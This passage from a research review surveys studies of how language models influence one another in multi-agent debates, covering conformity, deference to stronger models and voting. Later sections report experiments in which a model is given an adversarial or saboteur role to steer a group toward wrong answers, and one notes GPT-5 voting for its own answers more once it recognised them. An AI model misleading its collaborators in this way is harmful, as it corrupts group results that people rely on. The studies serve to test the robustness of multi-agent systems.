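It is less clear how much the mechanism matters when models can write whole arguments. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* examined multi-turn exchanges on questions with and without correct answers. Smaller models gave way to larger ones most of the time, but the larger models gave way more often when the experiment rotated the answers, so a model's identity was probably not the only cause. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) also found that on questions with a correct answer, participants who currently held it had more influence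 than those who held a wrong one. In an ordinary discussion, a strong model could benefit both from being right more often and from repeating itself more consistently, and its win rate alone would not separate the two effects. Some evidence from written arguments also suggests that size does not predict which model persuades the other.

Minegishi and colleagues also let every participant meet every other with equal probability, which few working systems do. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues simulated naming games on networks, using response patterns taken from four older models, with one model per population. The network mostly changed how fast the participants agreed. Forty-two combinations of model and word pair always reached agreement, and in 40 of them the same word won most runs on every network. In the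 other two, both with GPT-4o, the winning word changed when participants had only a few neighbours.

A participant's position mattered much more when some participants never changed their word, which is the extreme case of consistency. Passaro and colleagues measured how many such participants it took to overturn an established word. On the most unequal network, it typically took 16 percent of the population if they were placed at random, 3 percent if they had the most connections, and 35 percent if they had the fewest. A strong model at the centre of a network might gain influence in the same way, for example in the report pattern, where everyone else reads only the central participant's messages. Neither study tested this, because Passaro and colleagues did not mix models and Minegishi and colleagues did not use networks.

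## Small models that persuade larger ones

In the naming game, the largest model's word won most often in every family, but the largest model does not reliably prevail when models exchange answers with reasons. In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models disagree about a short text and exchange one message. In two of three families, the small and large models influenced each other about equally.

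### One exchange with a dissenting peer

The seven models were Gemma 3 with 4 and 27 billion parameters, Llama with 8 and 70 billion, Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion, and gpt-oss with 20 billion. Their three tasks were to decide whether a statement was positive or negative, whether the answer to a commonsense question was yes or no, and whether a comment was sarcastic or literal. The datasets for these tasks contained 238,682 texts in total.

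Each model first labelled every text ten times on its own and gave a short explanation each time. The researchers then picked cases where two models gave different answers. One model, the listener, read its own earlier answer and the other's opposing answer, both with explanations, and chose a label again. The two models then swapped roles on the same texts.

The measure is the change in the probability that the listener chooses the label $y$ that its peer supports:

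$$\Delta^{y}=p^{y}_{\text{after reading}}-p^{y}_{\text{alone}}$$

Suppose a listener, answering alone, calls a comment literal eight times and sarcastic twice. The researchers remind it of a "literal" answer, show it a peer's case for "sarcastic", and do this ten times. If it now answers "sarcastic" nine times, the probability of that answer has risen from 0.2 to 0.9, a shift of 0.7. If the peer has also sometimes answered "literal", they test the opposite direction too. If the listener starts from a "sarcastic" answer and then answers "literal" all ten times, the probability of "literal" has risen from 0.8 to 1, a shift of 0.2. The two shifts add up to an influence of 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

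A listener can also move away from its peer and become more attached to its own label. Laustsen and colleagues counted these negative shifts separately as "backfiring", which occurred in about 15 percent of exchanges on sarcasm, 12 percent on commonsense and 7 percent on sentiment. Most influence scores were above 0.5, so one contrary message usually had a large effect.

### Size and certainty

The table gives the influence scores on the sarcasm task for models from the same family, calculated from the study's detailed results.

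| Family | Small model moves large | Large model moves small |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama (8B and 70B) | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B) | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The two Gemma models were also nearly equal on commonsense (0.51 and 0.50) and sentiment (0.81 and 0.77), while the small Qwen model had much less influence than the large one on all three tasks.

In the Llama pair, there were 7,000 comments on which Llama 70B had always given one label and Llama 8B always the other. Llama 70B switched 67 percent of the time after reading Llama 8B's answer, while Llama 8B almost never switched. This resistance is poor evidence that Llama 8B was holding to a judgment about the comments, because it seems to have had a fixed preference for one label, which it gave every time to 86 percent of the comments. On another 369 comments, both models had always given the other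 label, and Llama 8B still switched to its preferred label in 83 percent of its second answers, even though the models had agreed.

Llama 70B was also easy to move towards that label. Qwen 72B, Gemma 27B and gpt-oss moved it by 0.80 to 0.90 on the comments where they disagreed with it in the same way. A small model can thus persuade a larger one because it happens to be biased towards a label that the larger one readily accepts.

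The comparison between families gives a stronger counterexample. Its smallest model, gpt-oss 20B, was the hardest of the four to move on sarcasm and one of the most persuasive. It moved Llama 70B by 0.58, while Llama 70B moved it by only 0.11. However, size is only a rough sign of capability across families, and the researchers did not rank the models by solo accuracy, so the result counts more against a rule based on size than against one based on accuracy.

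Across the models and tasks, greater certainty went with greater susceptibility to influence (a rank correlation of 0.61). Gemma 27B, for example, gave the same label all ten times to about 98 percent of the comments, and its average susceptibility of 0.89 was the highest of the four. Certainty here means only that a model repeats its answer. On sarcasm, most models repeatedly chose the same label for most texts, even though short comments offer little evidence. A model can do this without any good reason for its choice.

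### The listener matters more than the speaker

Laustsen and colleagues measured each model's susceptibility by averaging its scores as a listener, and its persuasiveness by averaging its scores as a speaker. Susceptibility varied more across models and tasks (standard deviation 0.19) than persuasiveness did (0.10), so replacing the listener tends to change the outcome more than replacing the speaker. Gemma 27B was both highly persuasive and highly susceptible.

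Qwen 72B's resistance to persuasion depended on seeing its own earlier answer. Llama 70B normally moved it by only 0.13 on sarcasm. That figure rose to 0.53 when the researchers removed both sides' explanations and left only the labels, and to 0.76 when they removed Qwen's earlier answer entirely. The same changes hardly affected Llama 70B. GPT-4.1 resembled Qwen in the everyday disputes, where it was hard to move once it had written down a verdict.

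The speaker's explanation also mattered. In one test, the researchers swapped the answers of Llama 70B and gpt-oss, so that each model saw the other's answer labelled as its own and its own labelled as the peer's. Llama 70B became harder to persuade (0.43 instead of 0.58) and gpt-oss easier (0.39 instead of 0.11). Laustsen and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss wrote more convincing explanations and that content mattered more than who presented it. However, gpt-oss's explanations averaged 23 words and Llama 70B's seven, so the test can't show whether better reasoning or greater length made the difference. The label also had an effect, since gpt-oss usually kept the answer labelled as its own even when Llama 70B had written it.

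The study used compressed versions of the models, which may behave differently from the full ones. It also gave equal weight to every combination of starting positions, however rare. Of the seven combinations behind Llama 70B's score of 0.41 against Llama 8B, one contained only 20 comments and another only seven. The scores describe how models respond to particular disagreements, not how often such disagreements would arise.

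### Weaker partners in a group

A strong model that is easily persuaded can lose accuracy in a discussion with weaker ones. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. GPT-4o mini was the strongest on all three tests and Mistral the weakest. The models first answered alone, then revised their answers simultaneously for two rounds, and a majority vote decided the group's answer.

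The table shows how discussion changed the accuracy of the majority vote, in percentage points. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, MMLU tests academic subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
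| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a weaker model can disrupt stronger ones, even when the strong models are in the majority. The best evidence comes from groups of Llama and Mistral. Groups of three Llamas lost accuracy by talking, so a weak partner cannot explain the whole loss, but replacing one Llama with Mistral made the loss about 3.5 to 4.5 points larger on every test. In a similar comparison for GPT-4o mini, the differences were only one to three points, which could easily be chance, since each test used 100 questions with five repetitions.

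A group of two Llamas and one GPT-4o mini scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K after discussion, which suggests that the strong model sometimes corrected the weaker ones. The table reports only accuracy, so it doesn't show whose answer the group adopted. Wynn and colleagues found that individual models changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other participant agreed with it.

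Capability did not consistently predict these losses. On GSM8K, the strongest and weakest models, GPT-4o mini and Mistral, both abandoned correct answers far less often than Llama. A prompt that promised a reward for correct answers was meant to discourage the models from agreeing for the sake of agreement, but it did not reduce the harmful changes and in many cases increased them.

### Leaving a wrong majority

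There is better evidence that strong models resist a mistaken group. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave groups of models logic puzzles about knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) and spies (who may do either). The models had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. They discussed one character at a time, speaking in turn, and each model could then revise its answer.

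Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the correct answer in 34.4 percent of the discussions it began as part of a wrong majority, and GPT-5 mini did so in 30.0 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which is weak on these puzzles, did so in only 3.6 percent in one of its groups. These figures don't measure how often a model persuaded the others.

A difference this large suggests that capability helps a model escape a wrong consensus, but a strong model may also just be better at solving the puzzle on a second attempt, whatever its partners write. Wu and colleagues did not test the models reconsidering alone. They also found that Flash-Lite's correction rate varied considerably between groups, so its partners affected the result too.

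Wu and colleagues' results on persuasion are less favourable to the strong model. As in Laustsen and colleagues' experiment, the better speaker did not necessarily get the better response. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 rate the quality of each argument. In puzzles with eight characters, teammates ended up correct 80 percent of the time when GPT-5 mini supplied a high-quality argument and 93 percent of the time when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. They suggest that weak models are poor at recognising a good argument. The groups' composition fits this explanation, because GPT-4.1 mini's teammates included the strong Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5 mini worked with two weaker models.

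### Flexibility in a simulated jury

Some researchers think that a model's flexibility is what matters, not its capability. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) re-enacted the 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a boy accused of murder. Each jury consisted of twelve copies of either GPT-4o or Llama 4 Scout, with the personalities of the film's jurors.

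Ersoz ran each model under three conditions: with the votes from the film assigned at the start, without assigned votes, and with assigned votes plus an instruction to keep an open mind. The table gives the average number of times a juror changed its vote per run.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Votes assigned | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No votes assigned | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Votes assigned, open-minded prompt | 1.0 | 6.0 |

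Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to agree. The other, a Llama jury without assigned votes, acquitted the defendant. Ersoz concludes that flexibility matters more than capability in deliberation, and attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback.

This is weak evidence. The study used two models and one story, with only three runs per condition, and Ersoz calls it exploratory. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4o's training, so the explanation is a guess. Many of the personalities, such as the angry father who is absolutely certain of the boy's guilt, also discourage a change of vote. Because no jury contained both models, the experiment cannot show which would have persuaded the other.

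There is still a fairly large difference in vote changes, with about 34 for Llama and eight for GPT-4o over nine runs each. This fits the finding that models differ in susceptibility for reasons other than capability. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes (2026)* also reports no consistent ordering by capability in a larger comparison of simulated social situations. GPT-4o mini, the least capable model there, conformed in 64 percent of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 79 percent and Llama 3.3 70B in 92 percent.

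### Changes of mind without any peer

A model that changes its answer after reading a peer's might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change their answers when they reconsider on their own. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those questions, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers with reasons.

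| Condition | Answers changed (percent) |
|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 37.0 |
| Seeing the others' answers | 46.9 |
| Seeing the others' answers and reasons | 50.6 |

The second row's figure of nearly half overstates the effect of peer pressure, because 55 percent of the copies that changed their answer after seeing the others' answers also changed it when they reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues therefore used a stricter measure of conformity, counting only copies that kept their answer when alone. Of these, 29.3 percent adopted a peer's answer after seeing it.

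Seeing peers' answers can stop a model from changing its own answer as well as cause it to change. About 11 percent of the answers changed when the copy was alone but stayed the same when it saw the others' answers. Subtracting one of the first two rows from the other partly cancels these effects, so the ten-point difference understates the peers' influence and doesn't conflict with the 29.3 percent figure.

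Models vary widely in how often they change their answers without seeing those of their peers. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Qwen3-Plus changed less often, 48 percent of the time, after seeing its peers' answers. A study without the reconsider-alone control could mistake a model that often changes its answers anyway for one that is easily persuaded by its peers.

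The researchers measured these high rates only on questions where the copies had already disagreed, so the rates do not apply to every question. On all of GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider, a difference of about eight percentage points due to the wording of the request alone.

The Llama 8B result shows that a score can be badly misleading when a second request alone changes a model's answer. The other experiments are open to this problem to different degrees. Wynn and colleagues counted changed answers without a control in which models reconsidered alone, so an unknown share of those changes has nothing to do with weaker partners. Laustsen and colleagues averaged over ten answers per text, which reduces random variation, and found almost no shift when the larger models' peers agreed with them. The request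 to reconsider is therefore less likely to have caused the large shifts they found, although an agreeing peer may itself make a model less likely to change its answer.

A control without any peer text may not be enough either. According to *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker (2026)*, a wrong answer inserted in the text without a speaker swayed a model in 91.6 percent of cases, compared with 51.3 percent when the same kind of answer came from one named peer. Some of what researchers call peer influence may therefore come from the presence of an answer in the prompt.

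GPT-4o changed many of its answers to multiple-choice questions but hardly any of its votes in Ersoz's jury. How readily a model changes its answers therefore seems to depend on the task and instructions.

### Why strong models prevail in other experiments

Laustsen and colleagues studied a single exchange, while the naming game continued for many rounds. This difference matters because Minegishi and colleagues attributed the strong models' success in the naming game to how consistently they repeat the majority label in their memory. Laustsen and colleagues' listener reads only one answer for each label, so it has no majority to follow. With $m=0.5$, the naming-game formula gives a probability of 0.5 for every value of assertion strength, so the mechanism that favoured large models in that game gives them no advantage in a first one-to-one disagreement.

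More rounds would not necessarily restore the large model's advantage, though. If Llama 70B had the same 67 percent chance of switching each time it read Llama 8B's answer, and Llama 8B never switched, the small model would win 89 percent of disputes after two exchanges. More rounds favor whichever model is less likely to switch. This calculation is untested, because nobody in these studies ran the same pairs for both one round and several.

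Differences between model families explain less. Laustsen and colleagues compared sizes within a family, as Minegishi and colleagues did, but still found small Gemma and Llama models that matched larger ones in the same family. Qwen 2.5 is the only generation in both studies, and its larger models won in both. Xu and colleagues mixed families in most of their groups, and their strong models won most disagreements on average.

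The type of task probably matters more. When a model can work out the answer to a question, the stronger model is right more often, and correct answers are somewhat more persuasive than wrong ones. When Hao and colleagues compared correct and wrong answers with the same amount of support in the group, copies of GPT-4o that had kept their answer when alone adopted an available correct answer 33 percent of the time and abandoned a correct one for a wrong one 24 percent of the time. A short comment that may or may not be sarcastic leaves less to work out, so a better reasoner has less reasoning to offer its partner. But the two Gemma models also had equal influence on commonsense questions, which have definite answers, so the type of task can be only part of the explanation.

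The number of opponents affects whether a model changes its answer. Hao and colleagues grouped each copy of GPT-4o that had a wrong answer with four peers and varied how many of those peers were right. When one peer was correct and the other three shared a wrong answer, 14 percent of the copies ended up correct. The figure was 61 percent with two correct peers and 89 percent with three. An earlier study, *Conformity in Large Language Models (2024)*, also found that conformity rises with the number of peers who agree. The effect may level off in larger groups, since *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models (2026)* found that going from five peers to ten often made little difference.

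The number of models on each side can help explain why GPT-4o mini's groups lost more accuracy on MMLU with two Mistrals than with one, but not why strong models won in Xu and colleagues' round-robin, where weak models were the majority. The strong models' better answers may have outweighed that majority, but so may their low susceptibility to persuasion. If the two Gemini models in the strong role were harder to persuade than their partners, they would have prevailed for a reason that may not apply to other strong models. To find out, researchers could first measure how readily each model changes its answer in one-to-one exchanges, with a control in which it reconsiders alone, and then put the same models into a mixed group.

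## When following the strongest model helps and when it harms

If one model in a group is right more often than the others, the group will usually do better when the others follow it, and a rule that limits its influence will lead to fewer correct answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, found that most of the improvement in their mixed groups came from weaker models adopting a stronger model's correct answers. The groups rarely reached a correct answer that no member had at the start.

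### Predicting the gain from a stronger peer

Each group had two receivers running on the same model and one peer running on a different model. All three answered alone, then read each other's full answers and revised simultaneously for four rounds. The questions were 262 hard competition problems from the MATH benchmark and the school math problems from GSM8K.

Nilayam and colleagues also ran groups of three receivers, to see how much the receivers improve when they only have copies of themselves to talk to. The gain from the peer is the receivers' improvement in the mixed group minus their improvement in the all-receiver group. The main analysis covers the first exchange, from the initial answers to the first revision, and finds that

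$$\Delta A\approx\kappa\,\Gamma^{+}\rho.$$

Here $\Delta A$ is the gain in percentage points. $\Gamma^{+}$ is the peer's advantage, which is its solo accuracy minus the receiver's, or zero if the peer is weaker. The reception, $\rho$, is the probability that a receiver whose initial answer was wrong has the right answer after the first exchange, given that the peer's initial answer was right. The researchers estimated the constant $\kappa$ as 1.088 from nine pairings of models. Their fitted line also adds about 0.6 points to every prediction.

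In one pairing, two copies of Qwen 2.5 72B worked with gpt-oss 120B. Working alone, Qwen solved 66.5 percent of the problems and gpt-oss solved 81.2 percent, a difference of 14.7 points. When Qwen was wrong and gpt-oss was right, Qwen corrected its answer 63.0 percent of the time. The predicted gain was 10.7 points (14.7 × 0.63 × 1.088 + 0.6), and the observed gain was 11.1.

| Receivers | Peer | Peer's advantage (points) | Reception (percent) | Predicted gain | Observed gain |
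|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss 120B | 36.0 | 71.0 | 28.4 | 28.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | gpt-oss 120B | 14.7 | 63.0 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | 23.3 | 17.9 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.8 | 78.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | −9.7 | 14.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The third row shows why the formula includes reception. Gemma 2 2B was far better than Llama 3.2 1B, but Llama rarely adopted Gemma's correct answers, so it gained little.

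Across the nine pairings, the product of advantage and reception explains 99.5 percent of the variation in the gain, while advantage alone explains 77.6 percent. But this difference comes almost entirely from the Llama 1B pairing, which had a single run of 100 questions. Without it, advantage alone explains 99.3 percent. The pairings therefore provide good evidence that a peer's advantage matters, but much less evidence that reception does.

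Nilayam and colleagues acknowledge that the close fit is also partly a result of arithmetic. If the peer solves every problem that the receiver solves, and some others, its advantage is exactly the share of problems that only the peer gets right. The receiver's gain is then, almost by definition, that share multiplied by the fraction of those problems that the receiver goes on to correct.

Predictions for new pairings test the formula better. The researchers kept Qwen 2.5 7B as the receiver and replaced one peer, Gemma 3 12B, with the stronger gpt-oss 120B, which raised the advantage from 9.1 to 21.5 points. For each peer, the formula used the reception measured with the other. It predicted a gain of 6.6 points with Gemma, where the observed gain was 7.9, and 15.1 points with gpt-oss, where the observed gain was 16.9. Reception was about the same with both peers, so this test again mainly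 supports the role of the advantage.

A model can change many answers in response to a weaker peer without becoming more accurate. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Gemma 3 12B was 10.8 points more accurate than its peer, Qwen 2.5 7B. When Gemma was wrong and Qwen was right, Gemma still switched to Qwen's answer 62.5 percent of the time. But it also switched away from more of its own correct answers, and its net gain of 1.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero. This was a single run of 300 questions.

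### What a discussion adds to its strongest member

An organiser who knows which model is strongest could skip the discussion and ask only that model. Nilayam and colleagues compared the two options in nine pairings with a stronger peer. A full discussion used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as one answer from the peer. Even in its best round, the group's majority answer was more accurate than that single answer in only three of the nine pairings.

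The groups also discarded correct answers. In five pairings the researchers examined in detail, the group ended up wrong on 7 to 30 percent of the questions even though at least one member had started with the right answer. It ended up right on only 1 to 3 percent after every member had started with a wrong answer.

In all five, the majority's best-round score was no higher than the peer's best-round score within the group. The peer may itself have improved through discussion, so its score before talking is not necessarily a ceiling on what the group can achieve. GPT-4.1 never scored above 75.9 percent in a group of its own copies, but it reached 82.7 percent alongside two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The group also reached 82.7 percent, about a point above the best score of an all-Gemini group. Discussion between models of similar strength may therefore improve the better one a little, although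 picking the best round afterwards inflates all of these figures.

### Groups that do not follow their expert

Groups of models may also fail to defer when they should. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four models a classic psychology exercise in which they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a yacht fire or a crash landing on the moon. One model in each group received the reasons behind the official ranking by the US Coast Guard or NASA.

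Pappu and colleagues told some groups who the expert was and tuned the prompt to encourage deference, but these groups' ranking errors were 59 percent larger than the expert's in the yacht exercise and 82 percent larger in the moon exercise. Groups that did not know who the expert was did about as badly, so recognising the expert was not the main difficulty. The researchers cite earlier research in which human groups matched their expert once they knew who it was.

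The transcripts suggest that the models compromised too much. In one moon discussion, the expert explained that a heater was of little use because spacesuits already control temperature, and another participant proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In the moon exercise, groups that proposed more compromises fell further behind their expert (a correlation of 0.55), and groups that deferred more came closer to it (0.44). The yacht exercise showed no significant relation. Larger groups did worse because more participants diluted the expert's view. The participants ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both old models.

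Pappu and colleagues also tested mixed groups of mostly newer models on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. These included SimpleQA, which has questions with short factual answers, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard academic questions.

| Benchmark | Best single model (percent) | Group without a hint | Group with a hint about the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
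| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

They report that groups fell short of their experts by 6.3 to 41.1 percent, but the expert score assumes that the group always picks whichever member is right. Compared with the best single model, groups that weren't told which member had the most expertise were clearly worse only on MATH-500. Groups that were told this for each question beat the best single model by five points or more on three benchmarks. However, the researchers identified the expert from the correct answers, which an organiser would not normally have.

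### A strong model with an adversarial role

Deference also leaves the group vulnerable to a strong model that tries to mislead it. Nilayam and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same peers in an adversarial role, trying to lead the group to a wrong answer. In the first exchange, receivers with a weaker peer abandoned correct answers barely more often than they did among copies of themselves. When the peer was stronger, the rate rose by 10.2 percentage points.

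By the last round, a cooperative gpt-oss 120B peer had raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B receivers by 21.4 points compared with the all-Qwen group, and an adversarial one had lowered it by 6.2 points. Across the six pairings with a stronger peer, the average loss in the first exchange was 4.8 points, but with so few pairings this was not statistically significant.

A weak adversarial peer can do harm too, over multiple rounds. On MuSiQue, the weaker Qwen peer had lowered Gemma's accuracy by 4.5 points by the last round, and an adversarial copy of Gemma had lowered it by 9.5 points.

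Pappu and colleagues found that groups did almost as well when one member tried to sabotage the result. They suggest that the tendency to compromise dilutes bad advice as well as expert knowledge. Their saboteur was no more capable than its partners, so the result is compatible with the other experiment, in which strong peers did more harm. A group trained or instructed to defer to its strongest member would lose this protection if that member were the saboteur.

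Choosing the right receiver may keep the benefit of following a strong model while reducing the risk. With gpt-oss 120B as the peer, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B both adopted most of its correct answers when their own had been wrong. When the peer was adversarial and began with a wrong answer, Llama gave up 31 percent of its correct answers in the first exchange, while Qwen gave up 2 percent. Across the nine pairings, how often a receiver adopted correct answers did not predict how often it gave in to an adversarial peer, though nine pairings are too few to rule out a connection.

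Honest mistakes can spread as well. In Xu and colleagues' round-robin, the prompts that gave the strong model the most influence did not give the group its highest accuracy. A strong model's influence helps only on questions that the model gets right and its partners would otherwise get wrong.

### Picking one answer instead of discussing

Another option is to collect an answer from every model and pick the best. *DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared this with three more elaborate methods on 270 questions, running each method three times with different random seeds. Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each wrote a draft. In the simple method, GPT-4o read all five drafts and chose one. This method won 82.5 percent of the time, and the best of the other methods won 13.8 percent.

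A win means that GPT-4o preferred the answer, which may still be incorrect. The four methods' win rates add up to about 100 percent, so each question appears to have had only one winner. A method that came a close second on every question would then score zero.

The result is weaker evidence against discussion than it appears from the numbers. GPT-4o chose the simple method's answers and then judged the comparison, so its judgments partly repeated its earlier preferences. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a second judge, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4 percent of the comparisons. Two of the three elaborate methods involved no discussion, since GPT-4o mini only ranked or scored the drafts. In the third, models argued for the drafts before GPT-4o picked a winner, which differs from a discussion in which models revise their own answers.

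The experiment also does not support always following the same strong model, because the chosen draft could come from any of the five. It suggests that organisers should compare a discussion with simple selection before choosing discussion. The debate used about 15,900 tokens per question, while simple selection used 6,400. A separate problem is how far organisers can trust the model that makes the selection.

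### Four models that vote

Discussion seems to work better when the members are closer in strength. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined four of that year's leading models. At each step, a model could propose a new answer or vote for an existing one, and a new answer cancelled all earlier votes. The model with the winning answer then read all the other answers and wrote the final version. They tested this method on GPQA Diamond, IFEval (which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly) and MuSR (reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries).

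| Accuracy (percent) | Group | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.4 | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 68.2 |
| IFEval | 88.0 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 66.0 | 63.6 |
| MuSR | 68.3 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 62.8 |
| Average | 81.2 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 |

The group did not differ significantly from its best member on any of the three tests. This is still useful, because the best member was Gemini on two tests and GPT-5 on the other, and nobody had to identify it in advance. However, the group did not differ significantly from GPT-5 on any test either, so using GPT-5 alone would have worked about as well with much less computation.

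By default, the voters did not know which model had written which answer. When Tian and colleagues showed them the models' names on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5's share of wins rose from 29.8 to 40.9 percent. GPT-5 was no more accurate on this test than Gemini or Grok, so its extra influence did not reflect greater ability on it.

The voters may have favoured GPT-5's answers because of its name, but GPT-5 also voted for its own answers more often once it could recognise them, up from 81.0 to 88.4 percent. Ties rose from 14.1 to 23.2 percent of questions, and the program broke them using a fixed order of the models. If GPT-5 came early in that order, some of its extra wins came from the tie-break. Tian and colleagues report how the votes changed but not whether the group's accuracy changed.

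Showing the votes already cast had a similar effect, raising the win rate of the answer that received the first vote from 54.1 to 67.8 percent. Both results support keeping answers anonymous and votes secret when an organiser wants the models to judge answers on their merits.

In two of the group's discussions, a rule of following the strongest model would have missed what Claude, the weakest member, got right. On a question about the distance to a quasar, Claude noticed that the others disagreed, redid the calculation and found the right answer, which the group adopted. On a question about which stars a telescope could measure, Claude correctly allowed for one star being too bright for the detector, but the group chose Gemini's wrong answer. Tian and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often a group should follow a weak member.

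The strongest member can also change with the task, as it did in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' chat rooms. The researchers therefore advise against looking for one best model to use alone, since a discussion among different models does well without anyone having to identify the strongest. This advice makes most sense when the organiser has no questions with known answers to test the models on. Nilayam and colleagues' formula also requires such questions, because measuring a peer's advantage takes test questions similar to the real ones.

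### Equal influence where no answer is correct

The case for deferring to the strongest model assumes that there is a right answer. There may not be one when models stand in for people with different interests, as in simulated planning meetings. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that every participant in such a discussion should have an equal opportunity to influence it. The paper presents measures of how a discussion unfolds, including one for domination.

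In their city-planning discussions, participants represented charities, private industry, public agencies and academia, based on interviews with people in Miami. In the political ones, they played US senators. Each participant rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), gave reasons, and could change its rating over up to five rounds. The influence of participant $a$ is

$$I_a=\sum_{b\neq a}\sum_{t=2}^{T} q_b^{\,t}\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\,|x_b^{\,t}-x_a^{\,t-1}|<|x_b^{\,t-1}-x_a^{\,t-1}|\,\right],$$

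where $x_b^{\,t}$ is participant $b$'s rating in round $t$. Whenever $b$ moves closer to the rating that $a$ gave in the previous round, $a$ receives credit. The size of the credit is $q_b^{\,t}$, a score from 0 to 1 that another model gives to $b$'s reasoning, so an unexplained change counts for little.

Dividing each participant's influence by the total gives its share, $p_a$. The shares of all $A$ participants then yield a single figure for the group:

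$$\text{Asymmetry}=1-\frac{-\sum_a p_a\log p_a}{\log A}.$$

The result is 0 if everyone has the same influence and 1 if one participant has all of it. For three participants with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, it is about 0.42.

One weakness of the measure is that it credits $a$ whenever $b$ moves towards $a$'s view, whatever the reason. If two participants hold the same view and only one argues well, both receive the same credit.

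Pitre and colleagues checked the measure by using prompts to make one participant dominate. The evenness score, the reverse of asymmetry, fell by 83 percent, and their other measures of the discussion fell by 26 to 34 percent. Evenness also fell, by 42 percent, when the prompts made participants agree without evidence. The measure therefore detects domination caused by the others' susceptibility as well as by a forceful speaker.

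They then showed people pairs of transcripts and asked which discussion was better. People chose the one with more even influence in 70 to 76 percent of pairs about city planning and 65 to 70 percent of pairs about politics. A model acting as judge matched their choices in only 56 to 63 percent of pairs. People had been told to consider how fairly influence was distributed, which explains some of their agreement with the formula. The result shows that the formula captures what people recognise as fair influence, but not that they would have valued it unprompted.

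Groups with more even influence also tended to answer more of the 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.50 to 0.55. This does not necessarily contradict the case for following the strongest model, because Pitre and colleagues gave the participants complementary roles, such as sceptic and verifier, so that each would have something to contribute. They accept that unequal influence can be desirable when one participant knows the answer. Even with these roles, accuracy stopped rising or fell once scores on several of their measures became high.

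Making influence more even can have drawbacks. In the political discussions, evenness rose from 0.66 with three participants to 0.84 with seven, while a measure of how satisfied the participants became with the outcome fell from 0.51 to 0.26.

Influence was slightly less even in groups that mixed different models (0.72) than in groups on a single model (0.78). Pitre and colleagues do not report which model gained influence. In a planning discussion, if the model representing a developer were more persuasive than the one representing residents, the outcome could favour the developer for a reason unrelated to either side's interests. Using the same model for every stakeholder would remove this source of inequality.

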